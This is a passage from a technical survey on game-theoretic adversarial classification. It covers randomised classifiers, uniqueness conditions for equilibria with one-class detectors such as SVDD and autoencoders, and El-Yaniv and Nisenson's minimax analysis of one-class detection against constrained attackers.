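The best mixture can never be worse than the best single classifier, because putting all the probability on one classifier is also a permitted mixture. Whether it is strictly better depends on how applicants respond. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ once applicants have responded to it, $R^*$ the lowest such rate for any single classifier, and $Q$ an even mixture of $f$ and $f'$. Geary and Gouk define

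$$\Lambda = R(f)+R(f')-2R(Q)$$

and show that the mixture beats the best single classifier exactly when $\Lambda>(R(f)-R^*)+(R(f')-R^*)$. This is a rearrangement of $R(Q)<R^*$. The more informative result splits $\Lambda$ into the contributions of three effects. In their model, certain acceptance is worth 2 more than certain rejection, so raising the chance of acceptance by a half is worth 1.

- **Deterrence.** It costs an applicant 1.5 to satisfy either classifier and 3 to satisfy both. Against one known classifier, cheating pays. Against the mixture, satisfying one classifier gains only 1 and satisfying both costs more than it gains, so the applicant does not cheat.
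- **Dilution.** If satisfying one classifier costs 0.5 and satisfying both costs 2.5, the applicant satisfies one and gets through half the time instead of always.
- **Settling.** One of the classifiers already accepts the applicant, and satisfying both would cost 1.2. The applicant would pay this if the other classifier were the only one in use, but not to raise the chance of acceptance from a half to one.

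Each effect reduces successful manipulation by both qualified and unqualified applicants. The mixture has the advantage if two classifiers are each close to the best available and most applicants who change their behaviour are unqualified. Accurate classifiers that rely on different features combine well, because changes that help an applicant pass one do little to help them pass the other.

Geary and Gouk tested classifiers that choose between two decision trees at random, with equal probability. They varied the difficulty of cheating and found that accuracy exceeded that of the best single tree by up to 0.13 on data about card fraud, 0.08 on consumer credit and 0.15 on house prices. The advantage disappeared when cheating was so hard that nobody tried it or so easy that everybody could do it. Using more than two trees brought little or no further gain.

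They also compared the published mixture with a single secret classifier. The secret classifier did as well or better at first, but on the card-fraud data it fell behind the mixture within 100 decisions once applicants shared their results. Applicants who pool their experience can identify a fixed classifier, but they still cannot predict the mixture's next random draw.

The model assumes that applicants maximise their expected gain, that they all face the same costs and that the defender knows these costs. It also assumes that each applicant makes only one decision. An intruder who needs a single success can keep trying. If each attempt gets a fresh draw, a 50% chance of getting through on one attempt becomes a 75% chance over two.

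### Which guarantees remain

The static prediction game and its randomised form are the only versions in the table that have both known conditions for a unique equilibrium and a solver proven to find it when those conditions hold.

| Version | Does a solution exist? | Is it unique? | What can a solver guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no randomising | Yes, under mild conditions | Yes, with equal curvature and enough regularisation | Convergence to the equilibrium |
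| Defender first, one best reply | Yes, for non-negative losses | Not necessarily, but a mismatch cannot occur | Usually a local optimum, or a global one for squared losses |
| Defender first, pessimistic about ties | Not always | Not necessarily | At most a point that meets necessary conditions |
| Randomised prediction game | Yes, under the three conditions above | Only under stricter conditions, which the tested version does not meet | Convergence under the stricter conditions |
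| Zero-sum with mixtures | Approximately, always | Not necessarily, but all equilibria have the same value | Convergence for a finite set of classifiers |

Every version in the table starts from labelled examples of both classes. Rota Bulò and colleagues named unsupervised learning, particularly clustering, as future work. Because a few well-placed poisoning points can badly disrupt a clustering, they suggested a game in which the attacker chooses a distribution for such points while the defender forms the clusters. One-class detection differs from both two-class classification and clustering, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson's one-class game also lets the detector randomise.

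## The same game written for a one-class detector

A one-class defender has no labelled attacks for the attacker to alter, so adapting the static prediction game requires first specifying what the attacker changes and how that affects the defender's loss. There seems to be no published theorem on this version of the game, but Rosen's condition still gives a direct test because it applies to any smooth game with convex losses.

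Two related games do have published solutions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* treats normal behaviour as random and outside both players' control, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing every Nash equilibrium. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, solve a zero-sum game in which the defender commits first and must keep false alarms within a limit. But both let the defender choose any classifier, whereas the defender in the static prediction game fits the parameters of a given type of detector to data.

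The versions below also keep normal data fixed. The original game let honest senders reword their mail, but an office computer does not change its network traffic to suit an intrusion detector. Fixing the normal data removes the common interest that caused trouble in the formality game. If the single legitimate message in that game stays at its original value of 0, the filter's weight affects only the regulariser, and $w=0$ is the only equilibrium.

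### A defender who fits only normal data

The simplest defender trains an ordinary one-class detector. Its cost $\theta_D(w)$ depends only on its parameters $w$ and the normal data, and the attacker's choice $\dot{x}$ appears only in the attacker's cost $\theta_A(w,\dot{x})$. The defender therefore trains the same detector whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's equilibrium move is the best reply to that detector. The order of moves doesn't matter because the defender would commit to the same detector if it moved first.

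The pseudo-Jacobian has a block of zeros where the attacker's move would affect the defender's slope:

$$J_r=\begin{bmatrix} r_0\nabla^2_{w,w}\theta_D & 0\\[2pt] r_1\nabla^2_{\dot{x},w}\theta_A & r_1\nabla^2_{\dot{x},\dot{x}}\theta_A\end{bmatrix}.$$

If each cost is strongly convex in its player's own choice and the lower-left block is bounded, a large enough $r_0$ makes this matrix positive definite. Rosen's constants can be any positive numbers, so the equilibrium is unique even without equal curvature or a lower bound on $\rho_D\rho_A$.

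The game predicts the attack but does not improve the detector. Suppose the normal data have their centroid at 0 and the attacker plans an attack 6 units away. If the attacker minimises the squared distance from the centroid plus the squared distance from the original plan, the attack moves to 3, and a detector with a threshold of 4 misses it. The defender could work this out in advance and still would not change the detector, because the defender's objective contains no penalty for missed attacks.

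Some ordinary detectors do not have a unique solution even without an attacker. *Towards Convexity in Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects earlier results on support vector data description (SVDD) showing that the centre of the sphere is always unique but the radius may not be. The radius is ambiguous exactly when the number of training points outside the sphere, multiplied by the penalty weight $C$ for leaving a point out, equals 1. With $C=0.02$ and fifty points outside, slightly enlarging the sphere increases the radius term of the objective by as much as it reduces the penalties. Each possible radius gives a different equilibrium. The defender's loss is the same in all of them, but a smaller sphere may catch an attacker who prepares for the largest one.

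### An invented second class

For the game to change the detector, missed attacks must enter the defender's cost. The defender can arrange this by inventing some attacks and letting the attacker move them. Let there be $n$ points in total, of which $k$ are invented attacks, and write $N$ for the normal points and $A$ for the attacks. With equal weights and a linear score, the costs are

$$\theta_D=\frac1n\sum_{i\in N}\log\big(1+e^{w^\top x_i}\big)+\frac1n\sum_{j\in A}\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top\dot{x}_j}\big)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

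$$\theta_A=\frac1n\sum_{j\in A}\log\big(1+e^{w^\top\dot{x}_j}\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{j\in A}\frac12\|\dot{x}_j-x_j\|^2 .$$

This game is Nash logistic regression with an invented second class and normal points that cannot move. Its pseudo-Jacobian is the original one with the normal points' rows and columns deleted. That makes it a principal submatrix of the original, so it is positive definite whenever the original is. (If a nonzero vector made the smaller matrix's quadratic form zero or negative, the same vector padded with zeros would do so for the larger matrix.) The equilibrium is therefore unique whenever the original theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium for the original game.

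The guarantee in fact holds under a weaker condition. In the proof by Brückner and colleagues, the regularisation bound comes from a sum over all the points that can move. That sum now covers only attacks, for which the players' slopes add up to a number between −1 and 1. The sum is therefore less than $k/n^2$, and the equilibrium is unique if

$$\rho_D\,\rho_A\ \ge\ \frac{k}{4n}.$$

If half the points are invented attacks, the product has to reach 0.125, compared with 1 in the original game. If one point in twenty is an invented attack, 0.0125 is enough.

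Two other conditions become easier to meet. The players' losses need equal curvature only on attacks, because the attacker cannot change normal points. The defender can therefore use any smooth convex loss for false alarms. The logistic loss also permits an unpenalised offset, which made the original theorem fail. The offset does not appear in the terms that can be negative, and the logistic loss has some curvature at every score, so changing the offset alone always gives a positive value in Rosen's test. The trigonometric loss lacks this property because it has no curvature at scores far from zero.

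Fixing the normal data changes the detector only slightly in the earlier example of one spam message at $+1$ and one legitimate message at $-1$, with both regularisation weights at 1. When both messages could move, the filter's equilibrium weight was 0.389 and the spam moved to 0.776. If the legitimate message stays at $-1$, the weight is 0.372 and the spam moves to 0.787, where the filter still catches it.

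#### Where the invented attacks come from

The result depends on the starting points the defender guesses for the invented attacks. A high $\rho_A$ keeps the attacks close to those points, so the equilibrium is only as good as the guess. A low $\rho_A$ makes the guess matter less, but the defender then has to regularise more heavily to keep the guarantee.

Researchers have often invented a second class without modeling a game. The one-class support vector machine in effect uses the origin as its second class. El-Yaniv and Nisenson cite work that used uniformly scattered points instead and enclosed the normal data in a much smaller region than the one-class machine did, at about the same false-alarm rate. Uniform scattering becomes harder with many features. Splitting the range of each of twenty features in half gives more than a million regions, most of which would contain no scattered points.

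A linear score may also be unsuitable. Suppose the normal data are centred on 0 and the invented attacks surround them evenly. No straight boundary separates the two groups, and the unique equilibrium is $w=0$. All observations then get the same score, so the attacker has no reason to move any of them.

In *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014) tested detectors on kinds of anomaly that were missing from the training data. They trained on two clusters of normal data and one of anomalies, then added two new clusters of anomalies to the test data. They measured detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1% and averaged the results over 25 repetitions. However many labels it was given, a support vector machine did worse than SVDD, which used no labels. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the methods that used labels did better than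 SVDD. The experiment had no attacker who responded to the detector, but a defender who invents attacks also risks preparing for the wrong ones.

The most accurate methods in the experiment with new anomalies kept SVDD's description of normal data and used labelled anomalies only to adjust it. This suggests adding invented attacks to a detector that measures distance from normal data, which would also solve the problem of attacks on all sides.

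### Distance from a centre

With a distance-based detector, the game may have no equilibrium without randomisation. A one-dimensional example is enough to show this. The normal data sit at 0, the defender chooses a centre $c$ and the attacker places an attack at $z$, both between −1 and 1. The squared distance from the centre is the anomaly score. The attacker wants a low score for the attack, while the defender wants a high one and also wants a low score for normal data:

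$$\theta_A=(z-c)^2,\qquad \theta_D=\lambda c^2-(z-c)^2 .$$

The number $\lambda>0$ is the weight on normal data relative to the attack. The attacker's best reply is always $z=c$, which puts the attack right at the centre. The defender's cost can be rewritten as

$$\theta_D=(\lambda-1)c^2+2zc-z^2,$$

and its shape as a function of $c$ depends on whether $\lambda$ is above or below 1.

If $\lambda>1$, the cost is convex in $c$, and the defender's best reply is $c=-z/(\lambda-1)$, or the nearest end of the interval if that value lies outside it. The defender moves to the opposite side of 0 from the attack, while the attacker moves to the centre, so $c=z=0$ is the only point where neither wants to move. Each player's expected cost is strictly convex in that player's own choice, so each has a single best reply to any mixture, and randomising cannot produce another equilibrium.

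If $\lambda<1$, the cost is concave in $c$, so the defender's best choice is always an end of the interval. If the defender starts at $c=1$, the attacker moves to $z=1$, the defender switches to $c=-1$, the attacker moves to $z=-1$, and the cycle repeats, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation.

The game has exactly one equilibrium with randomization. The attacker's best reply to a random centre is to play the average value of $c$. If that average were positive, the defender would always choose $c=-1$, and if it were negative, the defender would always choose $c=1$. Either choice contradicts the sign of the average, so the average must be 0. The attacker therefore plays $z=0$, and the defender chooses $c=1$ or $c=-1$ with equal probability. The defender's cost is then $\lambda-1$, which is lower than its cost of 0 at $c=0$.

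At $\lambda=1$ exactly, $z=0$ is in equilibrium with any distribution of centres that averages 0.

The mixed equilibrium is useless for detection because, wherever the centre lands, the normal data and the attack are both one unit away from it and get the same score. The defender gains more by moving the centre away from the attack than it loses by moving it away from the normal data.

#### Why the weight on normal data decides

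With both of Rosen's constants set to 1, the pseudo-Jacobian of this game is

$$\begin{bmatrix}2(\lambda-1)&2\\-2&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

For a vector $(u,v)$, this gives $2(\lambda-1)u^2+2v^2$, because the off-diagonal entries cancel. The matrix is positive definite exactly when $\lambda>1$. Unlike in the formality game, the interaction between the players does not affect this condition, because one wants the distance to be larger and the other wants it to be smaller. The condition can fail only because of the curvature of the defender's own cost.

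The same calculation works in any number of dimensions and with any number of points. If the defender adds weighted squared distances for normal points and subtracts them for attacks, the curvature of its loss is twice the total weight on normal points minus twice the total weight on attacks. The equilibrium is unique if the normal points have more total weight than the attacks. If the defender weights all points equally and invents 200 attacks to go with 100 normal examples, the attacks have more total weight, and the best centre always lies on the edge of the permitted region.

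A transformation cost does not change the condition. Suppose the attack starts at 1 and moving it to $z$ adds $\kappa(z-1)^2$ to the attacker's loss. This adds $2\kappa$ to the lower-right entry of the matrix, which was already positive. With $\kappa=2$ and $\lambda<1$, the game has an equilibrium without randomisation at $c=-1$ and $z=1/3$, so a game can fail Rosen's condition and still have such an equilibrium. But the centre is again at the end of the interval, one unit from the normal data.

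When $\lambda>1$, the game is useful only with a transformation cost. Without one, the attacker can imitate normal data perfectly, and the equilibrium centre is the ordinary centroid. With $\kappa=1$ and $\lambda=3$, the defender moves the centre to −0.2. The table compares this centre with the ordinary centroid for an attack that starts at 1, as the defender assumed, and for one that starts at −1.

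| | Centre at 0 | Centre at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of normal data | 0 | 0.04 |
| Score of an attack from 1, after the attacker moves it | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Score of an attack from −1, after the attacker moves it | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The equilibrium centre widens the gap between the attack and normal data from 0.25 to 0.32 if the attack comes from the guessed side, but narrows it to 0.12 if the attack comes from the other side.

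### Spheres with a free radius

The centroid detector fails at low $\lambda$ because the defender's reward for pushing an attack away has no limit. The version of SVDD with labelled anomalies limits this reward, since the defender incurs a penalty for each anomaly inside the sphere and gains nothing from pushing it further once it is outside. SVDD also chooses the radius during training, whereas Kloft and Laskov say that operators of centroid detectors usually set the threshold by hand after looking at the alarms.

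Even so, labelled anomalies make the usual SVDD problem non-convex. Görnitz and colleagues warn that a solver may find only a local optimum, may need several restarts and can fail completely. Liu and colleagues remove the difficulty with a change of variables. Let $a$ be the centre, $r$ the squared radius and $s=\|a\|^2-r$. The amount by which a point lies outside the sphere is then

$$h(x)=\|x-a\|^2-r=\|x\|^2-2a^\top x+s .$$

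For a fixed point $x$, this expression is linear in $a$ and $s$, so any convex penalty applied to it is convex in $a$ and $s$, for both normal points and anomalies. The squared radius, $\|a\|^2-s$, is also convex.

The requirement that $r$ cannot be negative is the remaining obstacle, because the pairs $(a,s)$ with $s\le\|a\|^2$ do not form a convex set. Liu and colleagues prove that this requirement can be dropped if normal data have enough weight. In their model, the defender's objective penalizes a large radius and rewards a wide margin between the sphere and the anomalies. The weights on these two terms must add up to less than the share of normal examples in the training set, which is 0.9 for 900 normal examples and 100 anomalies. Above that level, the best sphere shrinks to a single point.

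Their theorem covers fixed anomalies, but the change of variables also helps when an attacker can move them. The attacker's loss is convex in each attack's position, because $h$ is convex in $x$ and a higher score is worse for the attacker. If the attacks stay within a bounded convex region and normal data have enough weight, the game meets the existence conditions of Rota Bulò and colleagues, so it has at least one equilibrium without randomisation.

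SVDD's penalties have kinks, so Rosen's derivative test does not apply to them directly. It does apply if logistic losses replace them:

$$\theta_D=\frac1n\sum_{i\in N}\log\big(1+e^{h(x_i)}\big)+\frac1n\sum_{j\in A}\log\big(1+e^{-h(\dot{x}_j)}\big)+\rho_D\big(\|a\|^2-s\big),$$

$$\theta_A=\frac1n\sum_{j\in A}\log\big(1+e^{h(\dot{x}_j)}\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{j\in A}\frac12\|\dot{x}_j-x_j\|^2 .$$

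Let $u$ be a small change in the centre and $v_j$ a small change in attack $j$. Apart from terms that are never negative, Rosen's test gives

$$2\rho_D\|u\|^2+\frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{j\in A}\|v_j\|^2-\frac2n\sum_{j\in A}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{h(\dot{x}_j)}{2}\Big)\,u^\top v_j .$$

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1. The whole expression is therefore positive, unless $u$ and all the $v_j$ are zero, whenever

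$$\rho_D\,\rho_A\ \ge\ \frac{k}{2n}.$$

If only $s$ changes, the curvature of the logistic loss again makes the result positive. The game then has exactly one equilibrium if each player's set of choices is convex and bounded.

The bound is twice as strict as for a linear score, and it does not depend on the number of features. The radius $r$ also cannot be negative at the equilibrium if $\rho_D<\frac12-\frac kn$. If it were, every point would lie outside the sphere, and the combined pull of the normal points towards a larger sphere would be at least $\frac12-\frac kn$, which is more than the regulariser could offset. If one point in ten is an attack, for example, the defender can set $\rho_D=0.2$ and have a unique equilibrium for any $\rho_A$ of at least 0.25.

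#### Spheres in a kernel's feature space

SVDD with a Gaussian kernel is a linear detector in feature space. All mapped points have length 1, so their squared distance from the centre $a$ is $1+\|a\|^2-2a^\top\phi(x)$, which depends on $x$ only through the linear score $a^\top\phi(x)$. Görnitz and colleagues use the same property to turn their non-convex problem into an equivalent convex one.

Carrying this over to the game requires assuming that the attacker can choose points that match no real observation. The mapped observations lie on the surface of a sphere, so the midpoint between two of them lies inside it, and the attacker's set of choices is convex only if it includes such interior points. As in the original game, an equilibrium attack may then have no real counterpart.

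### Neural networks

A deep autoencoder is a neural network trained on normal data to compress each observation and then reconstruct it. It flags observations that it reconstructs badly. Its training problem is not convex, even without an attacker. The smallest possible autoencoder multiplies a number $x$ by a weight $p$ to encode it and by a weight $q$ to decode it, so its error is $(1-pq)^2x^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both reconstruct every number perfectly, but their midpoint, $(0,0)$, always outputs zero.

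Enough regularisation could make this problem convex, but it would also ruin the detector. Suppose the normal data are at −1 and 1 and the defender adds $\frac{\rho_D}{2}(p^2+q^2)$. The cost function can be convex only if $\rho_D\ge2$, and for those values the best weights are $p=q=0$, so the network reconstructs nothing.

The attacker's problem need not be convex either. A network trained to reconstruct two separate groups of normal data may have a low error near each group and a high error between them. The attacker's best reply can then jump from one group to the other after a tiny change in the network, but the fixed-point argument for an equilibrium requires best replies to change continuously. If the costs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, a mixed-strategy equilibrium still exists, but it may not be unique.

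The same difficulties arise for Deep SVDD, where a neural network supplies the features. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2020) describes the version with a fixed feature map as a convex problem that standard methods can solve. When the defender also chooses the network's weights, the distance from the centre is no longer a simple function of the defender's choices.

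### The conditions, detector by detector

The table assumes that the defender has invented some attacks, since otherwise the equilibrium detector is the ordinary one. It also assumes that the transformation cost is a squared distance and the players' choices are bounded. "Met if" marks an added assumption. The SVDD column is for spheres around the original features, and the linear column also covers SVDD with a Gaussian kernel.

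| Condition | Linear one-class detector | Centroid | SVDD | Deep autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth losses | Met if a logistic loss replaces the hinge | Met | Met if a logistic loss replaces the hinge | Met if the network is smooth |
| Defender's cost convex in its own choice | Met | Met if normal data outweigh attacks | Met if the problem is written in $a$ and $s$ | Failed |
| Attacker's cost convex in its own choice | Met | Met | Met | Failed |
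| Convex sets of choices | Met; with a kernel, met if the attacker can reach impossible points | Met | Met if normal data have enough weight to drop the limit on $r$ | Met |
| Equal curvature on attacks | Met if the attacker's loss mirrors the defender's | Met | Met if the attacker's loss mirrors the defender's | Met if the attacker's loss mirrors the defender's |
| Separable transformation costs | Met | Met | Met | Met |
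| Enough regularisation | Met if $\rho_D\rho_A\ge k/4n$ | Met, as the interaction cancels | Met if $\rho_D\rho_A\ge k/2n$ | Failed at any level that leaves a working detector in the example above |
| Single equilibrium guaranteed | Yes, under these assumptions | Yes, under these assumptions | Yes, under these assumptions | No |

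## One-class detection as a zero-sum game over attack distributions

El-Yaniv and Nisenson first analysed the one-class detection game in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006) and extended it in a 2010 paper. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $Q$ over observations, and the defender prepares for the worst $Q$ that the rules allow. The attacker has no original data to disguise, so the defender doesn't need to guess where attacks start, as a defender who invents attacks must.

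The defender knows the distribution $P$ of normal behaviour exactly, as it nearly would with a very large sample. It chooses a rejection function $r$, and the attacker then picks $Q$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{Q}$. The defender solves

$$\max_r\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[r(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[r(x)]\le\delta .$$

The game is zero-sum because the attacker's only goal is to minimise the share of attacks caught. Unlike the static prediction game, this game has no transformation cost. The proportion of observations that are attacks also does not matter. Flagging more observations never catches fewer attacks, so a randomising defender uses its whole false-alarm allowance however rare attacks are.

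Most of the results concern a finite list of possible observations, or events, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ under $P$ and $q_1,\dots,q_N$ under $Q$. Always flagging event $i$ uses $p_i$ of the allowance and catches a share $q_i$ of the attacks. El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the defender to an investor with $\delta$ to spend on assets with known purchase prices $p_i$ and selling prices $q_i$ that an opponent sets afterwards. A defender who knew $Q$ would first flag the events with the highest ratio $q_i/p_i$, but a one-class defender has to commit before knowing any of these ratios.

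### An attacker without limits

Suppose first that the attacker may choose any distribution. It then puts all its probability on the event that the detector is least likely to flag. A hard detector has to leave at least one event unflagged, or its false-alarm rate would be 1. The attacker uses that event every time, so the miss rate is 1.

A randomising defender does slightly better. The average of $r$ under $P$ is at most $\delta$, so the lowest value of $r$ is also at most $\delta$. The defender achieves this bound by flagging each event with probability $\delta$, which makes the miss rate $1-\delta$ whatever the attacker does. With $\delta=0.05$, the detector catches 5% of attacks because it flags 5% of all events at random.

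This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the defender flags at random and the attacker copies normal behaviour perfectly, $Q=P$. If $Q$ gave some events a higher ratio $q_i/p_i$ than others, the defender would shift its allowance to them. So a one-class game can have a unique equilibrium that is useless to the defender.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies whether one algorithm can learn to recognise data from many unfamiliar distributions, and proves that this cannot be guaranteed for all distributions. There too, some restriction on what the detector may face is necessary.

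El-Yaniv and Nisenson limit the distributions the attacker can choose. Limiting only what the attacker knows would not improve the best guarantee, because the guarantee must also hold against an attacker who guesses correctly.

### When low-density rejection is the best hard rule

Most one-class methods flag the least probable observations, but in 2006 El-Yaniv and Nisenson found no formal justification for this in the literature. They also found a case where it is wrong. Suppose normal observations follow $P=(0.06, 0.09, 0.85)$ and the false-alarm rate may not exceed $\delta=0.1$. A hard detector can flag the first event or the second, but not both, since that would raise the false-alarm rate to 0.15. If the only permitted attack is $Q=(0.01, 0.02, 0.97)$, flagging the first event catches 1% of attacks and flagging the second catches 2%, so the defender should flag the second even though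 it is more probable under $P$.

The gain in this example is tiny, but it can be much larger. Suppose the most common event has probability 0.09 and the attacker can use only that event. With $\delta=0.1$, a defender who flags it catches every attack, whereas low-density rejection catches none. Low-density rejection can still be suboptimal when the defender randomises. With $P=(0.2,0.8)$, $\delta=0.1$ and the single attack $Q=(0.1,0.9)$, the best rule never flags the rare event and flags the common one with probability 0.125. It catches 11.25% of attacks, while using the whole allowance on the rare event catches 5%.

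In all these cases the attacker must concentrate on common behaviour. The theorem on low-density rejection excludes such cases with two conditions on $\mathcal{Q}$.

1. **Attacks can move to rarer events.** Suppose that event $j$ is rarer than event $k$ ($p_j<p_k$) and that some permitted attack $Q$ has $q_j<q_k$. Then there must be another permitted attack $Q'$, identical on all other events, with $q_j+q'_j\ge q_k+q'_k$. Exchanging the two probabilities is enough to satisfy this.
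2. **Attacks can move between equally probable events.** If $p_j=p_k$, exchanging $q_j$ and $q_k$ in a permitted attack must give another permitted attack.

Under the first condition, at least one of the best hard rules never flags a common event while accepting a rarer one. Under both conditions, low-density rejection is one of the best hard rules.

The proof of the first part starts from a best rule that flags the common event $k$ but not the rarer event $j$, and swaps the two decisions. The false-alarm rate falls by $p_k-p_j$, so the new rule is still within the limit. If the attack that does most harm to the new rule uses $j$ at least as much as $k$, the old rule catches no more of it than the new one does. Otherwise, by the first condition, another attack does at least as much harm to the old rule as this one does to the new rule. Either way, the new rule's worst case is no worse than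 the old one's, and the defender can repeat the swap until no such pair is left.

The second condition matters only when events are equally common in normal behaviour. Suppose the false-alarm limit is 10% and five events make up 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 85% of normal behaviour. Low-density rejection then flags the first two events and either the third or the fourth. If attackers always use the third more than the fourth, flagging the fourth catches fewer attacks, although both choices count as low-density rejection.

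For randomised detectors, El-Yaniv and Nisenson use ratios of attack probability to normal probability instead of probabilities alone. Their condition requires that if $p_j\le p_k$ and a permitted attack has $q_j/p_j<q_k/p_k$, the attacker can also shift probability between these two events until $q'_j/p_j\ge q'_k/p_k$. At least one optimal rule then flags rarer events at least as often as more common ones, and equally probable events equally often. Low-density rejection may still be suboptimal, because the best rule may flag many events some of the time instead of always flagging a few.

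These theorems justify low-density rejection against attackers who are free to behave unusually. But El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that a sophisticated intruder may spy on legitimate users and imitate their most common behaviour. If such an intruder can also choose unusual behaviour, the theorems' conditions may still hold, but low-density rejection is then optimal only because no hard rule works.

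### An attacker who must differ from normal behaviour

The attacker becomes easier to catch if its behaviour has to differ from normal behaviour by some minimum amount. El-Yaniv and Nisenson measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\|P)=\sum_{i=1}^N q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

and require $D(Q\|P)\ge\Lambda$. The divergence is zero if $Q=P$ and grows as the attacker uses events more often than normal users do. An attack that always uses one event with probability $p_i$ has a divergence of $\log_2(1/p_i)$, or 1 bit for an event that makes up half of normal behaviour and 10 bits for one that occurs about once in a thousand observations.

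The order of $Q$ and $P$ matters because $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite if the attacker avoids even one event that normal users sometimes produce. An attacker could therefore satisfy any lower limit on $D(P\|Q)$ while imitating the most common event. The 2010 paper proves its results for a wider family of measures that includes the squared distance between $P$ and $Q$.

Call event $i$ rare if $p_i\le2^{-\Lambda}$ and common otherwise. The attacker can use a rare event alone, since this already gives a divergence of at least $\Lambda$, but not a common one. If every event is rare, the limit $\Lambda$ has no effect, and the defender can again do no better than flag at random.

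#### Why two events are enough

An optimal attack never needs more than two events. Suppose an attack uses three. The attacker can shift probability among them in two independent directions, and some combination of these shifts leaves the share of attacks caught unchanged. Because the divergence is strictly convex, it keeps rising when the attacker applies this combined shift in at least one of its two directions. The attacker can continue until one of the three events has zero probability. The resulting attack gets through just as often, and its divergence exceeds the required minimum. El-Yaniv and Nisenson use Lagrange multipliers to prove the stronger result that every optimal attack has at most two events, unless the attacker can put all the probability on one of the least-flagged events.

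If the attack does use two events, one is rare and the other common. The common event helps the attacker get past the detector, and the rare one provides the required divergence. For each such pair, let $q_{ij}$ be the probability of rare event $i$ at which the divergence is exactly $\Lambda$, with the remaining $1-q_{ij}$ on common event $j$. The defender now has to guard against only a finite number of attacks. If the events run from the least to the most probable, with equally probable events treated alike, it can find its best rule by solving a linear program:

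$$\begin{aligned}\max_{r,z}\quad & z\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i p_i r_i=\delta,\qquad 1\ge r_1\ge\dots\ge r_N\ge0,\\ & r_i\ge z\ \text{ for every rare event } i,\\ & q_{ij}r_i+(1-q_{ij})r_j\ge z\ \text{ for every rare } i \text{ and common } j.\end{aligned}$$

The solution $z$ is the share of attacks the detector is guaranteed to catch on average, so the miss rate is at most $1-z$. With 50 different probabilities there are at most 625 pairs, which standard software handles easily. There is no known formula for $z$.

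#### A two-event example

Let $P=(0.1,0.9)$, $\Lambda=1$ bit and $\delta=0.05$. The attacker has to solve

$$q\log_2\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{0.9}=1,$$

which gives $q\approx0.578$. It must therefore use the rare event in at least 57.8% of attacks, although normal users produce it only 10% of the time.

A hard detector cannot use this, because flagging the rare event would cause 10% false alarms, twice the limit. It therefore flags nothing and misses every attack. A randomising detector flags the rare event half the time and never flags the common one. Its false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, and it catches $0.5\times0.578$, or about 29%, of attacks. Part of this advantage comes from the size of the events relative to the limit. If the limit were 10%, the hard detector could always flag the rare event, and both detectors would catch 57.8% of attacks.

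The table shows how the guarantee depends on $\Lambda$, with $\delta$ still at 0.05.

| $\Lambda$ in bits | Least probability of the rare event in an attack | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.289 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.419 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.578 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.807 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.966 | 48% |

The detector is the same in every row except the first. Once $\Lambda$ exceeds $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits, the attacker can no longer use the common event alone, and the best rule is to flag the rare event half the time. The defender in this example therefore needs to know only whether $\Lambda$ is above this threshold. If the defender wrongly assumes that it is, the attacker can use the common event alone and this detector will catch nothing.

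A defender can instead fix the miss rate and minimise false alarms. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, under mild conditions, this problem has the same solutions as the original. In the example with $\Lambda=1$, the defender has to accept a false-alarm rate of 8.7% to catch half of all attacks. To catch 90%, it also has to flag most of the common events, which raises the rate to 79%.

#### Equilibrium and uniqueness

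The defender's rule and the attack in this example form a Nash equilibrium, but a best rule and the best reply to it do not always do so. If the rare event is split into two, so that $P=(0.05,0.05,0.9)$, the best rule flags each rare event half the time. The attacker's best reply puts probability 0.441 on one rare event and the rest on the common event, and the detector catches 22% of attacks. A defender who knew which rare event the attacker would use could always flag that one and catch 44%. To prevent this, the attacker has to choose between the two rare events at random and keep the choice secret.

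If the attacker may randomise in this way, the minimax theorem guarantees that the finite game has an equilibrium. All equilibria give the same miss rate, as in the zero-sum game of Meunier and colleagues, but the best detector need not be unique. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with sixteen events, each of probability 0.05, and one of probability 0.2. With $\Lambda=3$, the linear program returns random flagging, and with $\Lambda=3.2$ it has other solutions that are no better than random flagging.

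At 3.2 bits, an attack that combines the common event with a rare one has to put exactly 0.8 on the rare event. The sixteen rare events together also make up 0.8 of normal behaviour, so the defender gains nothing by moving its allowance to them. Above 3.2 bits, the defender does gain from this move. For example, at 3.6 bits with $\delta=0.2$, flagging each rare event a quarter of the time catches 22% of attacks, while random flagging catches 20%.

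### Simulations with fifty events

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared the best hard and randomised rules on artificial distributions with 50 events and a false-alarm limit of 5%. They varied $\Lambda$ from 0.5 to 12.5 and, for each value, generated 50 distributions of each of two kinds. For the first kind, they drew the smallest probability at random from the values up to $2^{-\Lambda}$, drew the other 49 from a uniform distribution and rescaled them to make the total 1. The second kind consisted of bell curves with random widths, divided into 50 bins.

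Both rules were ineffective at small $\Lambda$. As $\Lambda$ grew, the randomised rule had a significantly lower worst-case miss rate than the hard rule, until the difference disappeared at large $\Lambda$. El-Yaniv and Nisenson report the same pattern for other numbers of events and other false-alarm limits.

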